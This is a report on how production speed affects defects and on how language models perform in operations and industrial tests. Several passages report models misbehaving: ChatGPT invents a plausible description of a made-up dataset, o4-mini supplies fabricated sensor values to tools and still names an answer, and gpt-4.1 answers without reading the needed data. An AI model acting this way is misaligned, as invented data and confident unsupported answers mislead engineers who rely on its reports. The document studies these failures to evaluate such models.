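Tabaszewski, Twardowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Monitoring of Tool Wear during Grey Cast-Iron Turning*, fitted the equation to carbide tools cutting cast iron at three speeds. They counted a tool as worn out when the wear at its corner reached 0.3 mm. The fitted equation is T = 10¹² ÷ V^4.1, where T is tool life in minutes and V is cutting speed in metres a minute. It gives a life of about 268 minutes at 216 metres a minute, 58 minutes at 314 and 15.5 minutes at 433. Doubling the speed cuts the tool's life by about 94 percent.

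Whether this causes defects depends on when the plant changes its tools. Suppose it changes them after every 60 minutes of cutting. By the same equation, a tool lasts about 70 minutes at 300 metres a minute, so the plant replaces it before it wears out. At 330 metres a minute, a tool lasts 47 minutes, so the plant cuts parts with a worn-out tool for the last 13 minutes before each change. Changing tools every 45 minutes would avoid this, but the plant would use more tools and stop more often, and the cost formula above includes neither.

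Wear doesn't build up evenly, which is another reason why the curve can be flat and then steep. According to *Metacognitive Learning Approach for Online Tool Condition Monitoring* (2017), the side of the tool that touches the newly cut surface wears quickly at first, then steadily, then quickly again near the end of the tool's life. *Analysis of Secondary Adhesion Wear Mechanism on Hard Machining* reports no significant wear in a 30-minute test cutting titanium at 50 metres a minute, but at 200 metres a minute the tool failed after 29 seconds.

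The effect of a worn tool on the part is harder to predict. Müller, Berndt and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Tool Wear on the Surface Texture in Turning* that earlier studies agree that roughness changes over a tool's life but disagree on how much and in which direction. Some found that roughness rose steadily, while others found that it fluctuated by a smaller amount. The result seems to depend on the metal, the cutting conditions and the kind of wear. An adviser could therefore predict the tool's life correctly and still be wrong about the number of rejected parts.

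### When speed and quality improve together

Better cooling channels in a mould can shorten the cycle without making the parts worse, because they remove heat both faster and more evenly. *Towards Enhancing the Potential of Injection Molding Tools through Optimized Close-Contour Cooling* gives two reasons for redesigning the channels: uneven cooling causes warping, and slow cooling lengthens the cycle. However, the supervisor would have to get a new or modified mould, which is a different decision from changing the setting to 27.

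The supervisor can change the mould temperature, but general advice about it is easy to misapply. *Molded Part Warpage Optimization Using Inverse Contouring Method* reports that a hotter mould can reduce warping but needs a longer cooling time, and that parts get worse without the extra time. In the polypropylene experiment, where cooling times were short, hotter moulds gave larger deviations. A chatbot that recommends a hotter mould to reduce warping and a shorter cycle to increase output could be repeating advice that is sound separately but doesn't work together.

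In machining, a higher speed sometimes gives a better surface. Soft metals can stick to the cutting edge at low speeds and spoil the finish, and cutting faster helps prevent this. Speed also affects chatter, a vibration that leaves marks on the part. *Integration of discrete-event dynamics and machining dynamics for machine tool* (2022) uses a diagram that shows which combinations of spindle speed and depth of cut cause chatter. Engineers obtain the diagram by tapping the tool and measuring how it vibrates. The depth at which chatter begins rises and falls as speed increases, so a cut that chatters at one speed may be smooth at a higher one.

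Slowing down one step can also raise a plant's output. *When slower is faster* describes a semiconductor plant where leaving the product in its chemical baths slightly longer made it easier to coordinate the movements between baths, and throughput rose by 30 percent. The people who ran the project reported this result themselves, but it shows why the time at one station is a poor guide to the output of the whole plant.

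A factory can raise output and quality together as it gains experience. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just introduced a redesigned model and a new production process. In the first eight weeks, defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 while weekly output climbed. The improvement came from finding and fixing problems, not from running the line faster, and managers may have increased the speed because quality was improving. For the three weeks when a second shift was starting up, the first shift's defect rate was about 15 percent higher than expected from its experience. The researchers suggest that the plant may have moved people from fixing the first shift's problems to helping the second.

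"Faster" can also mean a shorter total time from raw material to shipment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Merit of Making Things Fast* argues that shortening this time improves quality, partly because it forces managers to cut stocks and batch sizes. A part may spend most of that time waiting, so the argument doesn't support taking three seconds off the cooling time.

### Production pressure in working plants

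The best-known study of production pressure and product failures is Shah, Ball and Netessine's *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*. They linked data on North American car assembly lines to recalls recorded by the US road-safety regulator to find which plant conditions went with more recalls for manufacturing faults. The data covered seven carmakers, 32 plants, 80 models and 232 combinations of model and year from 2000 to 2006, according to the university release *Overtime and adding options led to auto recalls costing $167 million* (2016).

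Cars from plants running above 100 percent of capacity, which means overtime or an extra shift, had more than eight additional recalls, at an estimated cost of $167 million over the seven years. Four more factory-installed options were associated with two additional recalls and an estimated $46.2 million in costs. Making several models on one line was associated with more recalls only when utilisation was also high.

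According to the release, the dollar figures are based on $200 per car and 10,000 cars per recall, which comes to $2 million a recall. But $167 million for eight recalls is about $21 million each, so one of the published inputs is probably wrong.

The relationship between utilisation and recalls may be flat and then steep, like the curve for warping. Netessine writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Avoiding the Damage of Product Recalls* that plants can work perfectly well up to 98 percent of capacity, after which the chance of a recall rises significantly, and that 5 percent more utilisation brings 13.6 percent more manufacturing recalls. The article differs from the journal paper on some points, such as reporting a large benefit from making only one model per plant, so the direction of utilisation's effect on recalls is more certain than its size.

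The study cannot establish that overtime caused the recalls, because nobody assigned plants to overtime at random. A popular product may keep its plant busy and also attract more complaints and closer attention from the regulator. A plant that is struggling with quality may also need overtime to catch up. Utilisation also differs from cycle time, since a plant can exceed 100 percent utilisation by working longer at the same speed. The study's proposed explanations are tired workers and less experienced temporary staff.

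They also suggest that inspectors under pressure miss more mistakes. In the moulding shop, if the defect rate rose only to 1.2 percent at 27 seconds, a good part would cost $1.53 and the faster cycle would be cheaper. But if inspectors also missed 15 percent of defective parts instead of 10, the cost would be $1.65. The scrap count could even look better, because the plant would be finding fewer of its bad parts.

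*The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (2020) comes closer to isolating a cause by using the weeks after payday to separate the effect of staff turnover from other problems on the line. It estimates that product failures in customers' hands rise by 0.74 to 0.79 percent for each 1 percent increase in weekly turnover. This supports the idea that inexperienced staff lower quality, but it is not evidence about the effect of speed.

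The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment with bonus pay. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers at five Chinese firms who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts of GPS devices. Each worker spent one period with a bonus for high hourly output and another with only an encouraging letter, in random order. Inspectors secretly checked everything the workers made. Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

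The number of good units still rose because defects were rare, averaging 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. By the cost formula, the increase in defects could cancel that gain if escapes were expensive, but a manager who counted only good units would still have called the bonus a success. The study counted defects per opportunity, so the share of defective units may have been higher than these rates suggest.

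The trade-off appeared only among workers on a fixed hourly wage, whose defect rate rose by 97 percent. Those already paid by the piece produced slightly more, with no significant change in defects. The letter alone raised output by about 9 percent over the workers' starting level, and defects didn't rise significantly after adjusting for differences between workers. The researchers chose tasks where the factories normally checked no more than 5 percent of the work and didn't record who had made a faulty unit. Workers who expect someone to trace their mistakes may respond differently.

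None of these studies changed the speed of a machine, but Assembly Magazine reports a case in which engineers did. To raise output, they replaced screwdrivers that turned at 1,100 revolutions a minute with ones that turned at 1,800 to 2,600. Complaints followed, and the company's component engineers traced every one they investigated to the drivers. Because the investigations started from complaints, the case can't show how many screws the faster drivers tightened without trouble.

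## Written tests of calculation and industrial knowledge

Calculating the cost of a good part or the output of a production line takes only a few lines of arithmetic once someone supplies the inputs. Researchers began testing language models on such problems within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first answers ranged from excellent to absurd. Later models do much better on the same kind of question, so the harder problem now is judging what a good score implies about a model's advice in a plant.

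### An operations exam in January 2023

For *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT five questions from the final exam of an operations management course at the Wharton School, where he teaches, and graded the answers.

| Question | Correct answer | ChatGPT's first answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of an iron-ore plant | Second reactor, 50 tons an hour | The same | A+ |
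| Stock needed for $3 million of yearly sales | $500,000 | The same | A+ |
| Bottleneck of a cranberry plant | Dryer | Dryer, with wrong calculations | C at best |
| Average wait for a voting machine | 25 minutes | 50 minutes | About C |
| True statements about kanban | Two of five | Three of five, one with a proviso | A+ |

The iron-ore question required ChatGPT to calculate the second reactor's capacity before comparing the steps. The question said only that the reactor holds 200 tons and the ore stays inside for four hours. ChatGPT divided 200 by four to get 50 tons an hour, recognized this as the lowest capacity of the seven steps, and explained why the faster steps could not raise the overall output.

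ChatGPT made the worst errors on the cranberry plant problem. Trucks carrying 75 barrels each unload at five docks and take 8 minutes apiece, so the docks can receive 5 × 60/8 × 75, or about 2,800 barrels an hour. ChatGPT multiplied 5 by 8 by 75, when it should have divided by 8, and gave the product as 300 instead of 3,000. It then named the dryer, at 600 barrels an hour, as the step with the lowest capacity, although its own figure for the docks was half that.

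ChatGPT correctly named the dryer as the bottleneck, but only by luck. The plant receives 1,500 barrels an hour, and only the 70 percent that are wet go through the dryer, so it needs to handle 1,050. ChatGPT ignored the mix of wet and dry berries and compared only capacities. If the dryer could handle 1,100 barrels an hour, it would still have the smallest capacity in the plant, but it would keep up with the wet berries. The bottleneck would then be the separator, which can process 1,200 of the 1,500 barrels. In that case, a manager who used ChatGPT's method would buy a bigger dryer without increasing the plant's output. When Terwiesch reminded ChatGPT about the two kinds of berry, its answer improved to a B-.

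In the voting question, ten people an hour each spend an average of five minutes at one machine, which is therefore busy five-sixths of the time. People still queue, because they arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer than others. For this kind of randomness, the formula is:

Average wait = average service time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) = 5 × (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 25 minutes

ChatGPT instead took the 50 minutes in each hour when the machine is busy and gave that as the wait. Queues are easy to get wrong because they grow quickly near full capacity. At 10.8 voters an hour, 8 percent more, the average wait would be 45 minutes. Queues of parts waiting for a busy machine grow in a similar way.

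After a hint to use queueing theory, ChatGPT first gave up. On a second try, it answered 30 minutes, which wrongly included the five minutes spent voting. The next day it solved the original question without a hint. Terwiesch wondered whether it had learned or had been lucky. Luck seems more likely, since ChatGPT's answers to the same question varied.

ChatGPT's overall grade was B to B-, just enough for a student to be excused from the course. One professor, Terwiesch, gave that grade after marking five answers, and his marking was sometimes generous. One question concerned kanban, a system of cards that lets a station make more parts only when the next station needs them. Terwiesch had included a trap, the statement that kanban always reduces inventory, but he gave ChatGPT an A+ for marking it true "if implemented correctly".

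### Control charts in February 2023

Statistical process control uses measurements from production to detect when a process has changed. Its main tool is the control chart, which typically plots the average of each small group of parts in order, with limits three standard deviations either side of the centre. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a cause. In *How Generative AI Models Such as ChatGPT Can Be (Mis)used in SPC*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write code for such charts, explain the concepts behind them and draft material for a company.

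The first program, meant to draw a control chart for 20 groups of four measurements, stopped with an error. When the researchers corrected the setting named in the error message, the program ran but plotted individual measurements instead of group averages. Fixing this took a second correction that no error message indicated, so an engineer who stopped once the program ran would have used the wrong chart.

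A second program, among other faults, drew control limits at two standard deviations. If the output of a stable process is normally distributed, limits at three standard deviations give a false alarm about once in 370 points, and limits at two give one about once in 22. Operators who investigate a false alarm every day or two would probably soon ignore the chart.

ChatGPT also incorrectly described the two phases of control charting. In Phase 1, engineers examine existing data, remove the effects of unusual events and work out how the process behaves when stable. In Phase 2, they use the resulting limits to monitor new production. ChatGPT described Phase 1 as monitoring the average over time and Phase 2 as adding the variation. A plant that followed this explanation might calculate its limits from a period when the process was unstable, and those limits could be too wide to detect later problems.

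The researchers asked ChatGPT to chart a dataset called "bigfish" from a well-known software package, but they had invented the name. ChatGPT wrote the code and added that each group contained five observations. When asked about the data, it gave a believable description and a believable reason for their inclusion in the package. This is more worrying than the arithmetic errors because the answer contained no internal contradiction that a reader could notice.

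ChatGPT did better when the researchers supplied more of the work. It explained a correct program well and translated it into another programming language, and the translation ran without changes. It also gave a sensible outline for explaining a signal to a manager. But it did not first ask what type of chart was being used, how the plant had set the limits or whether the process could be stopped for an investigation. Megahed and colleagues point out that a human consultant would have asked such questions.

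### Harder calculations in 2025

Two years later, newer models passed a much more difficult exam. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave them eight problems from past doctoral qualifying exams at Columbia Business School. Stochastic modelling is the mathematics of systems with random elements, including queues and uncertain demand. The researchers marked the answers by hand, with a pass mark of 60 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.75 percent, its o1 scored 94.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.6. The school keeps these problems and their solutions private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Most of the lost marks were for missing calculations or proof steps.

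The same study shows that an exam score can be a poor predictor of performance on a more practical task. Kumar and colleagues gave five models six problems, each of which required writing a program to simulate a system and search for the best decision. One problem was how much stock to order from a cheap, slow supplier and how much from an expensive, fast one. On this problem, o1 and GPT-4o mishandled orders in transit and unmet demand, and their programs produced absurd costs. GPT-4o also failed on a textbook problem whose answer is a known formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of the three models in the qualifying exam, did best on these tasks, finding nearly optimal solutions to five of the six problems.

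*Beyond Words* (Kuzmanko, 2025) found much lower accuracy on questions that look easier. The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 management problems that each took two to five steps, such as dividing a budget or calculating the hours a job needs. Only 28.8 percent of the 900 answers were exactly right.

Different rules explain some of the gap between the two studies. The doctoral exam gave partial credit and let the models write out their reasoning, whereas Kuzmanko told them to give a number without an explanation and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Preventing models from writing out intermediate steps is a poor way to get a calculation from any of them. Half of the answers were within a factor of about 1.18 of the correct value. That may be close enough for a rough budget, but in the moulding example the cost of a good part differs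 by only 9 percent between the two cycles, so an 18 percent error could reverse the recommendation.

Answers tended to be less accurate for problems with more constraints, but this effect disappeared when the analysis controlled for other features of the problems. Kuzmanko also concludes that irrelevant figures reduced accuracy, but the study's own regression suggests the opposite, and such effects are hard to separate with only 20 problems. Asking the same question on three different days did not significantly improve the answers.

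### Industrial knowledge in 2026

Calculation is only part of what a plant needs from an adviser. The largest recent test of industrial knowledge is *IndustrialKnowEval*, published in November 2026, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialKnowEval*, put 43,282 questions to 18 models. The questions cover aerospace, electric power, metallurgy, rail, cars, petroleum and chemicals, at four levels:

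- Memory questions ask for a fact, a definition or a standard value, and have one correct option.
- Comprehension questions ask how something works, again with one correct option.
- Reasoning questions have several correct options, and a model must select all of them and no others.
- Engineering application questions ask for a diagnosis, a prediction or an improvement in free text.

| Model | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Application |
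|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.7 | 92.9 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 83.0 | 60.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 53.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Average of 18 models | 70.4 | 77.9 | 50.7 | 68.6 |

The first three columns are percentages of correct answers. The last is an average mark out of 100 from another language model.

The table exaggerates how much worse models are at reasoning than at recalling and applying facts, because much of the dip in the third column comes from all-or-nothing marking. When Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for the options, the average reasoning score rose from 51 to 85. On a smaller set in which every question had a single correct option, all 12 models still did worse on reasoning than on comprehension, averaging 69.5 percent and 80.5 percent respectively.

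Memory questions that ask for a specific value from a technical document were among the hardest for every model. On the smaller set they averaged 53.8 percent, while every type of comprehension and reasoning question averaged at least 64 percent. This result matters most to a supervisor, because a model that correctly explains why a thick part needs longer to cool may still give the wrong cooling time. It is safer to ask the model for the explanation and take the number from the material supplier's data sheet.

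Asking a model the same question again is probably a weaker check on its answer than it was in 2023. GPT-5 answered each reasoning question five times, and its answers were all correct or all incorrect for 88.6 percent of the questions. A supervisor who gets the same answer twice has learned that the model is consistent, but the answer may still be wrong.

GPT-6 Sol was the only model in the test from OpenAI's current generation, and it beat GPT-5 by 10.5 percentage points across the first three levels. Newer models on sale in December 2026 may do better. The main test ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning effort, although raising the effort on a sample of questions added less than two points. The models had no manuals or search tools, so the scores measure what they remember, and a plant that supplies its own documents could get better answers.

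### When models write the questions and mark the answers

Wang and colleagues used one model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, to write the questions, because no group of experts could write so many in a reasonable time. The model processed passages from textbooks, standards and research papers and wrote a question at each level, with the answer. Software and human reviewers then rejected about 5,300 of the original 48,604 questions, leaving 43,282.

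A model might write questions that suit models like itself, so the researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 questions from some of the same passages. The 12 models ranked similarly on both sets, and Qwen models showed no clear advantage on the questions Qwen wrote.

Every question can be answered from the passage it is based on, a limit that no such check can remove. The process therefore cannot produce a question to which the best reply is a request for more information, such as "How many parts fail at that speed?" The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that future tests use real maintenance records and assess whether a model requests missing information.

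The marking is less reliable. Qwen-Plus also graded the free-text answers, and its marks averaged 14 points higher than GPT-6 Sol's for the same answers. The two judges disagreed on which OpenAI model was better. Qwen-Plus placed GPT-5 above GPT-6 Sol, as the table shows, while GPT-6 Sol was much more favourable to its own answers than Qwen-Plus was. That could be favouritism or better judgement. Three experts marked 50 of the answers, and their ranking was closer to GPT-6 Sol's, but their marks fell between those of the two judges.

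The format of a question can affect a model's score more than the choice of judge does. Qwen-Plus, which was also one of the models tested, answered 97 percent of engineering application questions correctly when it could choose from four options. When it wrote its own answers, its average mark was 73. On a sample where an answer was marked correct only if it included every key point and contradicted none, it scored 18 percent. This last rule may be too strict for an exam, but it is close to the moulding supervisor's situation, where advice that covers cooling, warping and scrap but omits the clip station is wrong.

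Language models seem to grade answers more reliably when they have a complete worked solution for comparison. In the study of doctoral exams, GPT-4o's marks differed from the human marks by 3.8 points out of 100 on average, and by 11.3 at most.

A marking scheme can also discourage guessing. In *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave models one point for each correct option selected, deducted three for each wrong one, and gave none for options left unselected. Selecting an option therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above 75 percent. This roughly matches the stakes in a plant, where a wrong coating or temperature does more harm than an admission of ignorance. The researchers cite a commercial model that recommended nickel plating for titanium aircraft fasteners, which they say an aviation standard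 forbids because hydrogen can make the metal brittle.

Liu and colleagues also had a model write their questions, and experts reviewed a sample of about 300.

### Open-ended engineering problems

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on problems at three levels. First-level problems, such as calculating the energy a drone uses in half an hour, need one formula. Second-level problems, such as working out whether the drone's battery can last for a route that is partly uphill, need several steps. The third level has 43 problems from modelling competitions, with incomplete information, conflicting aims and no single right answer.

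Most models got 70 to 90 percent of the first level right. On the second level, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 80 percent, while several small models scored below 40 percent. On the third level, the best models earned about 7 points, while the human solutions averaged 8.74. Models were fairly good at picking out the relevant information but weaker at applying specialist knowledge and dealing with uncertainty.

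The human score of 8.74 is a high bar, because the solutions came from prizewinning competition entries and top students. An ordinary engineer given an afternoon might not reach it either. The models are also about a year and a half old, and their successors may now match the human score.

In the most useful part of the study, Zhou and colleagues rewrote problems from the first two levels, changing the numbers and setting but keeping the structure. On the second level, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell by 11.4 points, which suggests that it had partly relied on having seen similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2 points. When the researchers supplied the necessary formulas and constants, the small model gained 16.6 points, and it gained about as much again when they removed the engineering context, leaving a plain mathematical problem. Much of the difficulty for this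 model was turning a description into the right equation. This weakness is likely to be more serious in a small model that a plant runs on its own computers, perhaps to keep its data private, than in the leading models.

### Work samples judged by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pieces of work instead of exam questions. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human's, without being told which was which. Of the seven models in the study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, beating or tying with the human's version in 47.6 percent of comparisons on a public set of 220 tasks.

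The five manufacturing occupations are mechanical engineers, industrial engineers, purchasing agents, production supervisors, and shipping and inventory clerks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 76 percent of comparisons on the clerks' tasks but only 17 percent on the industrial engineers' tasks, one of its lowest results. Industrial engineers decide such things as line speeds and staffing, so their figure is the most relevant to the questions a plant might ask an adviser. It should carry little weight on its own, since the public set has only five tasks per occupation.

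More recent figures for engineering work are scarce. *Joules-to-GDP*, an October 2026 comparison of AI output with experts' work, reports that the open model GLM 5.2 won or tied in 69 percent of architecture and engineering tasks. The 95 percent interval runs from 38 to 91 percent, so the model could be clearly worse or clearly better than the experts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, gives no GDPval score but lists results from other tests of professional work, such as 40.9 percent on OpenAI's own data-science tasks. Epoch AI's November 2026 trial of office work has more current results for the newest models, and none of the models tested met the standard for an employee.

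A win in GDPval means that an expert read two deliverables and preferred one, but nobody carried out the plan in either. For example, one report on whether to cut a moulding cycle to 27 seconds might have clear charts and a persuasive argument but omit the cost of defective parts reaching customers, while another is plain but gets that cost right. An experienced reader might or might not notice the omission, and no parts have been made at 27 seconds to show which report is correct.

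Experts also disagree with each other. Two human graders gave the same verdict on 71 percent of comparisons, so a preference is partly a matter of taste, and Patwardhan and colleagues say that graders considered style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), it won 45 percent of comparisons on Excel files and 48 percent on PowerPoint files but only 14 percent on plain text, which is what a supervisor who types a question into a chatbot usually gets. Appearance may explain only some of that gap, because the occupations differ between formats.

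The win rate also treats all losses alike, so a report with an untidy table counts the same as one that would result in cracked parts reaching a customer. For routine documents that an expert will correct anyway, the win rate may be a good guide to how much time a model could save. For decisions about a machine, it matters more how bad the model's worst answers are.

### From the exam to the plant

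In nearly all these tests, someone has already assembled the relevant facts, which rarely happens in a plant. Terwiesch's iron-ore question included everything needed to find each step's capacity. GDPval tasks come with up to 38 reference files, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. When they removed some of the context from the tasks, the models did worse.

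An examiner could turn the moulding decision into a question by listing the costs, the defect rates and the share of defects that inspection misses, and asking which cycle gives the lower cost per good part. The models that passed the doctoral exam would probably answer correctly, as would many students. The supervisor instead asks, "Can we cut the cycle to 27 seconds?" This question leaves out every number except the cycle time, and it doesn't specify cost per good part as the measure to use. Models often choose a definition without mentioning that they had a choice, as they did in the earlier tests with ambiguous database requests.

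A rough formula separates the two abilities:

Chance of sound advice ≈ chance that the model has the right facts and definitions × chance that it reasons correctly from them

Written tests mostly measure how well a model reasons from the facts it has. If a model reasons correctly 95 percent of the time but has all the facts in only half of the cases, its advice will be sound slightly less than half the time, apart from lucky guesses. Raising its test score to 100 percent would barely help. Supplying the facts, or getting the model to ask for them, could nearly double the share of sound advice.

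A poor score is more informative than a good one if the test resembles how the plant would use the model. A model that cannot find a bottleneck when the question lists every capacity is unlikely to find one from a vague description. But a model that fails to recall a technical value may do well once it can search the manual, and newer models can run code to do the multiplication that a 2023 model got wrong.

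OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine missing details from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If it does so reliably, that would help a supervisor more than a slightly higher exam score, but the announcement includes no measurements of this on factory questions.

A plant can test in an afternoon whether a model notices missing information. Staff take a decision whose outcome they already know, write it as a complete exam question and check that the model solves it. They then remove one fact at a time, such as the defect rate at the new speed or the capacity of the next station, and start a fresh conversation for each version. If the model still answers confidently without a fact needed to decide the question, its exam score is weak evidence that its advice will be reliable when staff leave something out.

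## Experiments with models that query plant data

When a supervisor leaves a number out of a question, a model connected to the plant's data may be able to look it up. To do this, it has to find the right records and combine them properly. Exam questions rarely test this, but several experiments in 2026 did. The welding study by Ajenifujah and colleagues is the most useful of these experiments because its design separates the agent's mistakes from those of the system it queries.

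### Six questions about a batch of welds

The monitoring system in the study records four signals during each weld, including the power and movement of the vibrating tool. One neural network uses these signals to classify the tool as new, worn or damaged, and another uses them to classify the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated. The researchers had usable data from 268 welds, about 30 for each of the nine combinations of tool and surface condition.

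An agent could access this system only through ten tools. It first had to load a weld, and could then call other tools to get the ratings, the confidence in them or the sensor averages. These tools took no weld number and always returned data for the weld loaded last. The agent received a question and the list of tools, but no advice on how to proceed.

In July 2026, six models answered each of six questions three times, giving 18 attempts per question. A short script applied the rule in each question to the same monitoring outputs, and an answer was graded correct only if it matched the script's result exactly.

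| Question | Correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| How many welds have a tool rating with confidence below 0.99? | 18 |
| Which sensor differs most between two welds? | 17 |
| Which weld has the largest average movement signal? | 15 |
| Which is the first weld whose tool is not rated new? | 14 |
| Which weld has the highest probability of a worn tool? | 13 |
| Which weld has the highest confidence in its surface rating? | 13 |

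All the questions except the sensor comparison concerned the same eight welds. The score for counting was perfect, but the right answer was zero, so an agent that read the same weld eight times would also have got it right. The right answer to the surface question was the first weld on the list, which an agent could have named without comparing anything.

All six models were correct on every question about a single weld. The errors appeared when an agent had to collect values from several welds, and they depended heavily on the model:

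| Model | Original questions, correct out of 18 | Reworded questions, correct out of 81 | Cost per reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 69 | $0.05 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12 | 58 | $0.02 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7 | 44 | $0.05 |

Accuracy on the original questions ranged from 39 to 100 percent. For the reworded test, the researchers wrote 27 versions of three of the questions, from a bare instruction to a long story with an irrelevant detail. Longer versions did not make the models consistently less accurate. More expensive models were not reliably more accurate either, since Haiku 4.5 did at least as well as Opus 4.7 at a quarter of the cost.

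### Where the wrong answers came from

The 15 failures mentioned earlier came from a rerun of four of the questions with more detailed logs. In ten, the agent never retrieved the deciding value. In four, it had the value but applied the rule wrongly, and the remaining failure resulted from invalid tool calls.

In one example of a missing value, gpt-4.1 had to find the first weld whose tool was not rated new. The right answer was weld 12891, the fourth on the list, which Sonnet 4.6 found by loading and reading one weld at a time. But gpt-4.1 loaded all eight welds first, so it read only the rating of the last one, 12970, and answered 12798, the first on the list. It had used 9 of its 60 permitted tool calls, so the limit did not cause the failure. In nine of the 15 failures, all from the two GPT-4.1 models, the model loaded eight welds in a row and then answered with the first.

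The invalid tool calls came from o4-mini on the question about the movement signal. It made eight calls to a tool that accepts no input and supplied made-up sensor values in seven of them. The software rejected those seven, so o4-mini had real data for only one weld, but it still named a winner. The rejections appear in the log as errors. The log of gpt-4.1's search contains only valid calls, so software that watches for failed calls would miss the problem. A check would have to compare the welds the agent read with the welds the question covered.

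### The interface, near-ties and extended thinking

Much of gpt-4.1's trouble came from a default setting that let it request several tool calls in one turn, which made it easy to load eight welds before reading any. In October 2026 the researchers switched this option off, limiting each turn to one call. The model then answered correctly in all 60 attempts, compared with 25 of 60 under the default setting.

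The 39 percent score is therefore better evidence about tools that depend on a hidden state, in this case which weld is loaded, than about what gpt-4.1 can do with plant data in general. A plant that builds its own tools could require the weld number in every call, which should make it harder for the model to read the wrong weld. Ajenifujah and colleagues are testing that design but had not reported results as of November.

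The question about the most worn tool caused a different kind of error. The monitoring system gave five of the eight welds a probability of almost exactly 1, and agents were to choose the first on the list if there was a tie. In 9 of 27 reworded attempts, Opus 4.7 treated a difference of about 2.6 billionths as real and passed over the first tied weld. Haiku and Sonnet each made this mistake once. Such a small difference has no practical importance to an engineer, so these errors matter less than the missing readings, but they could still send a technician to the wrong weld. Stating how close two values must be to count as tied would fix the problem.

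Extended thinking, the optional reasoning mode in the Claude models, made no difference to accuracy, but the researchers tried it only on questions that Opus and Sonnet already answered correctly, so it could not have improved their accuracy. Opus did no extra reasoning in any of the 12 logged runs, and Sonnet did some, but its results did not change.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma-4-26B plan the steps for 40 maintenance questions. Turning on the model's reasoning mode raised its clarity score from 61 to 92 percent and reduced invented content from 12 to 5 percent, but did not improve data retrieval or the order of the steps. A plant that uses a reasoning mode could therefore get clearer answers that still rely on the same incomplete data.

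### A faithful answer can be wrong about the weld

An agent could earn full marks in the welding study by faithfully reporting the monitoring system's output, whether or not that output was correct. The system's surface ratings were 57 percent accurate on unfamiliar tool conditions. Guessing among three equally common surface conditions would be right about 33 percent of the time. The system's tool ratings were 92 percent accurate on surface conditions missing from the training data.

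If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight tool ratings in a batch are right is 0.922⁸, or 52 percent, and the chance that all eight surface ratings are right is 0.568⁸, or about 1 percent. An agent could retrieve every rating, apply the rule perfectly and still report a list of contaminated welds that is almost certainly wrong somewhere. The ratings would probably be more accurate under conditions the system had seen in training.

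Even a correct surface rating does not establish that a weld is good. Contamination tends to weaken the joint, but measuring a particular joint's strength requires a separate test. A plant therefore needs to know the error rates of both the agent and the monitoring system, and improving the agent does not reduce the monitoring system's errors.

### Better tools and better-organised data

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks that were harder than the welding questions, which a short script could answer. The tasks included estimating how long a bearing will last, diagnosing a motor fault and deciding whether maintenance is worth its cost. The agents had 39 tools, most of which ran published engineering methods. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8 percent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6 percent. As in the welding study, most failures were orchestration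 errors, usually correct tool calls made in the wrong order.

Opus 4.6 did much worse without the tools. It had to write its own analysis and completed only 25 percent of the tasks. For 24 tasks about batteries, the researchers also compared running the tools with searching equivalent evidence stored as text. Such a search can find a passage about battery wear, but it doesn't calculate a particular battery's remaining life. On questions phrased loosely, as an operator might ask them, the success rate was 80.6 percent with the tools and 48.6 percent with the text search. On more precisely worded questions, it was 91.7 percent with the tools and 73.6 percent with the text search.

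Agents scored 21.3 percentage points lower when they had to find the relevant data themselves than when the task supplied it. They also handled unfamiliar equipment badly, with success falling from 84.1 percent to 42.7 percent when a method developed for bearings had to work on motors.

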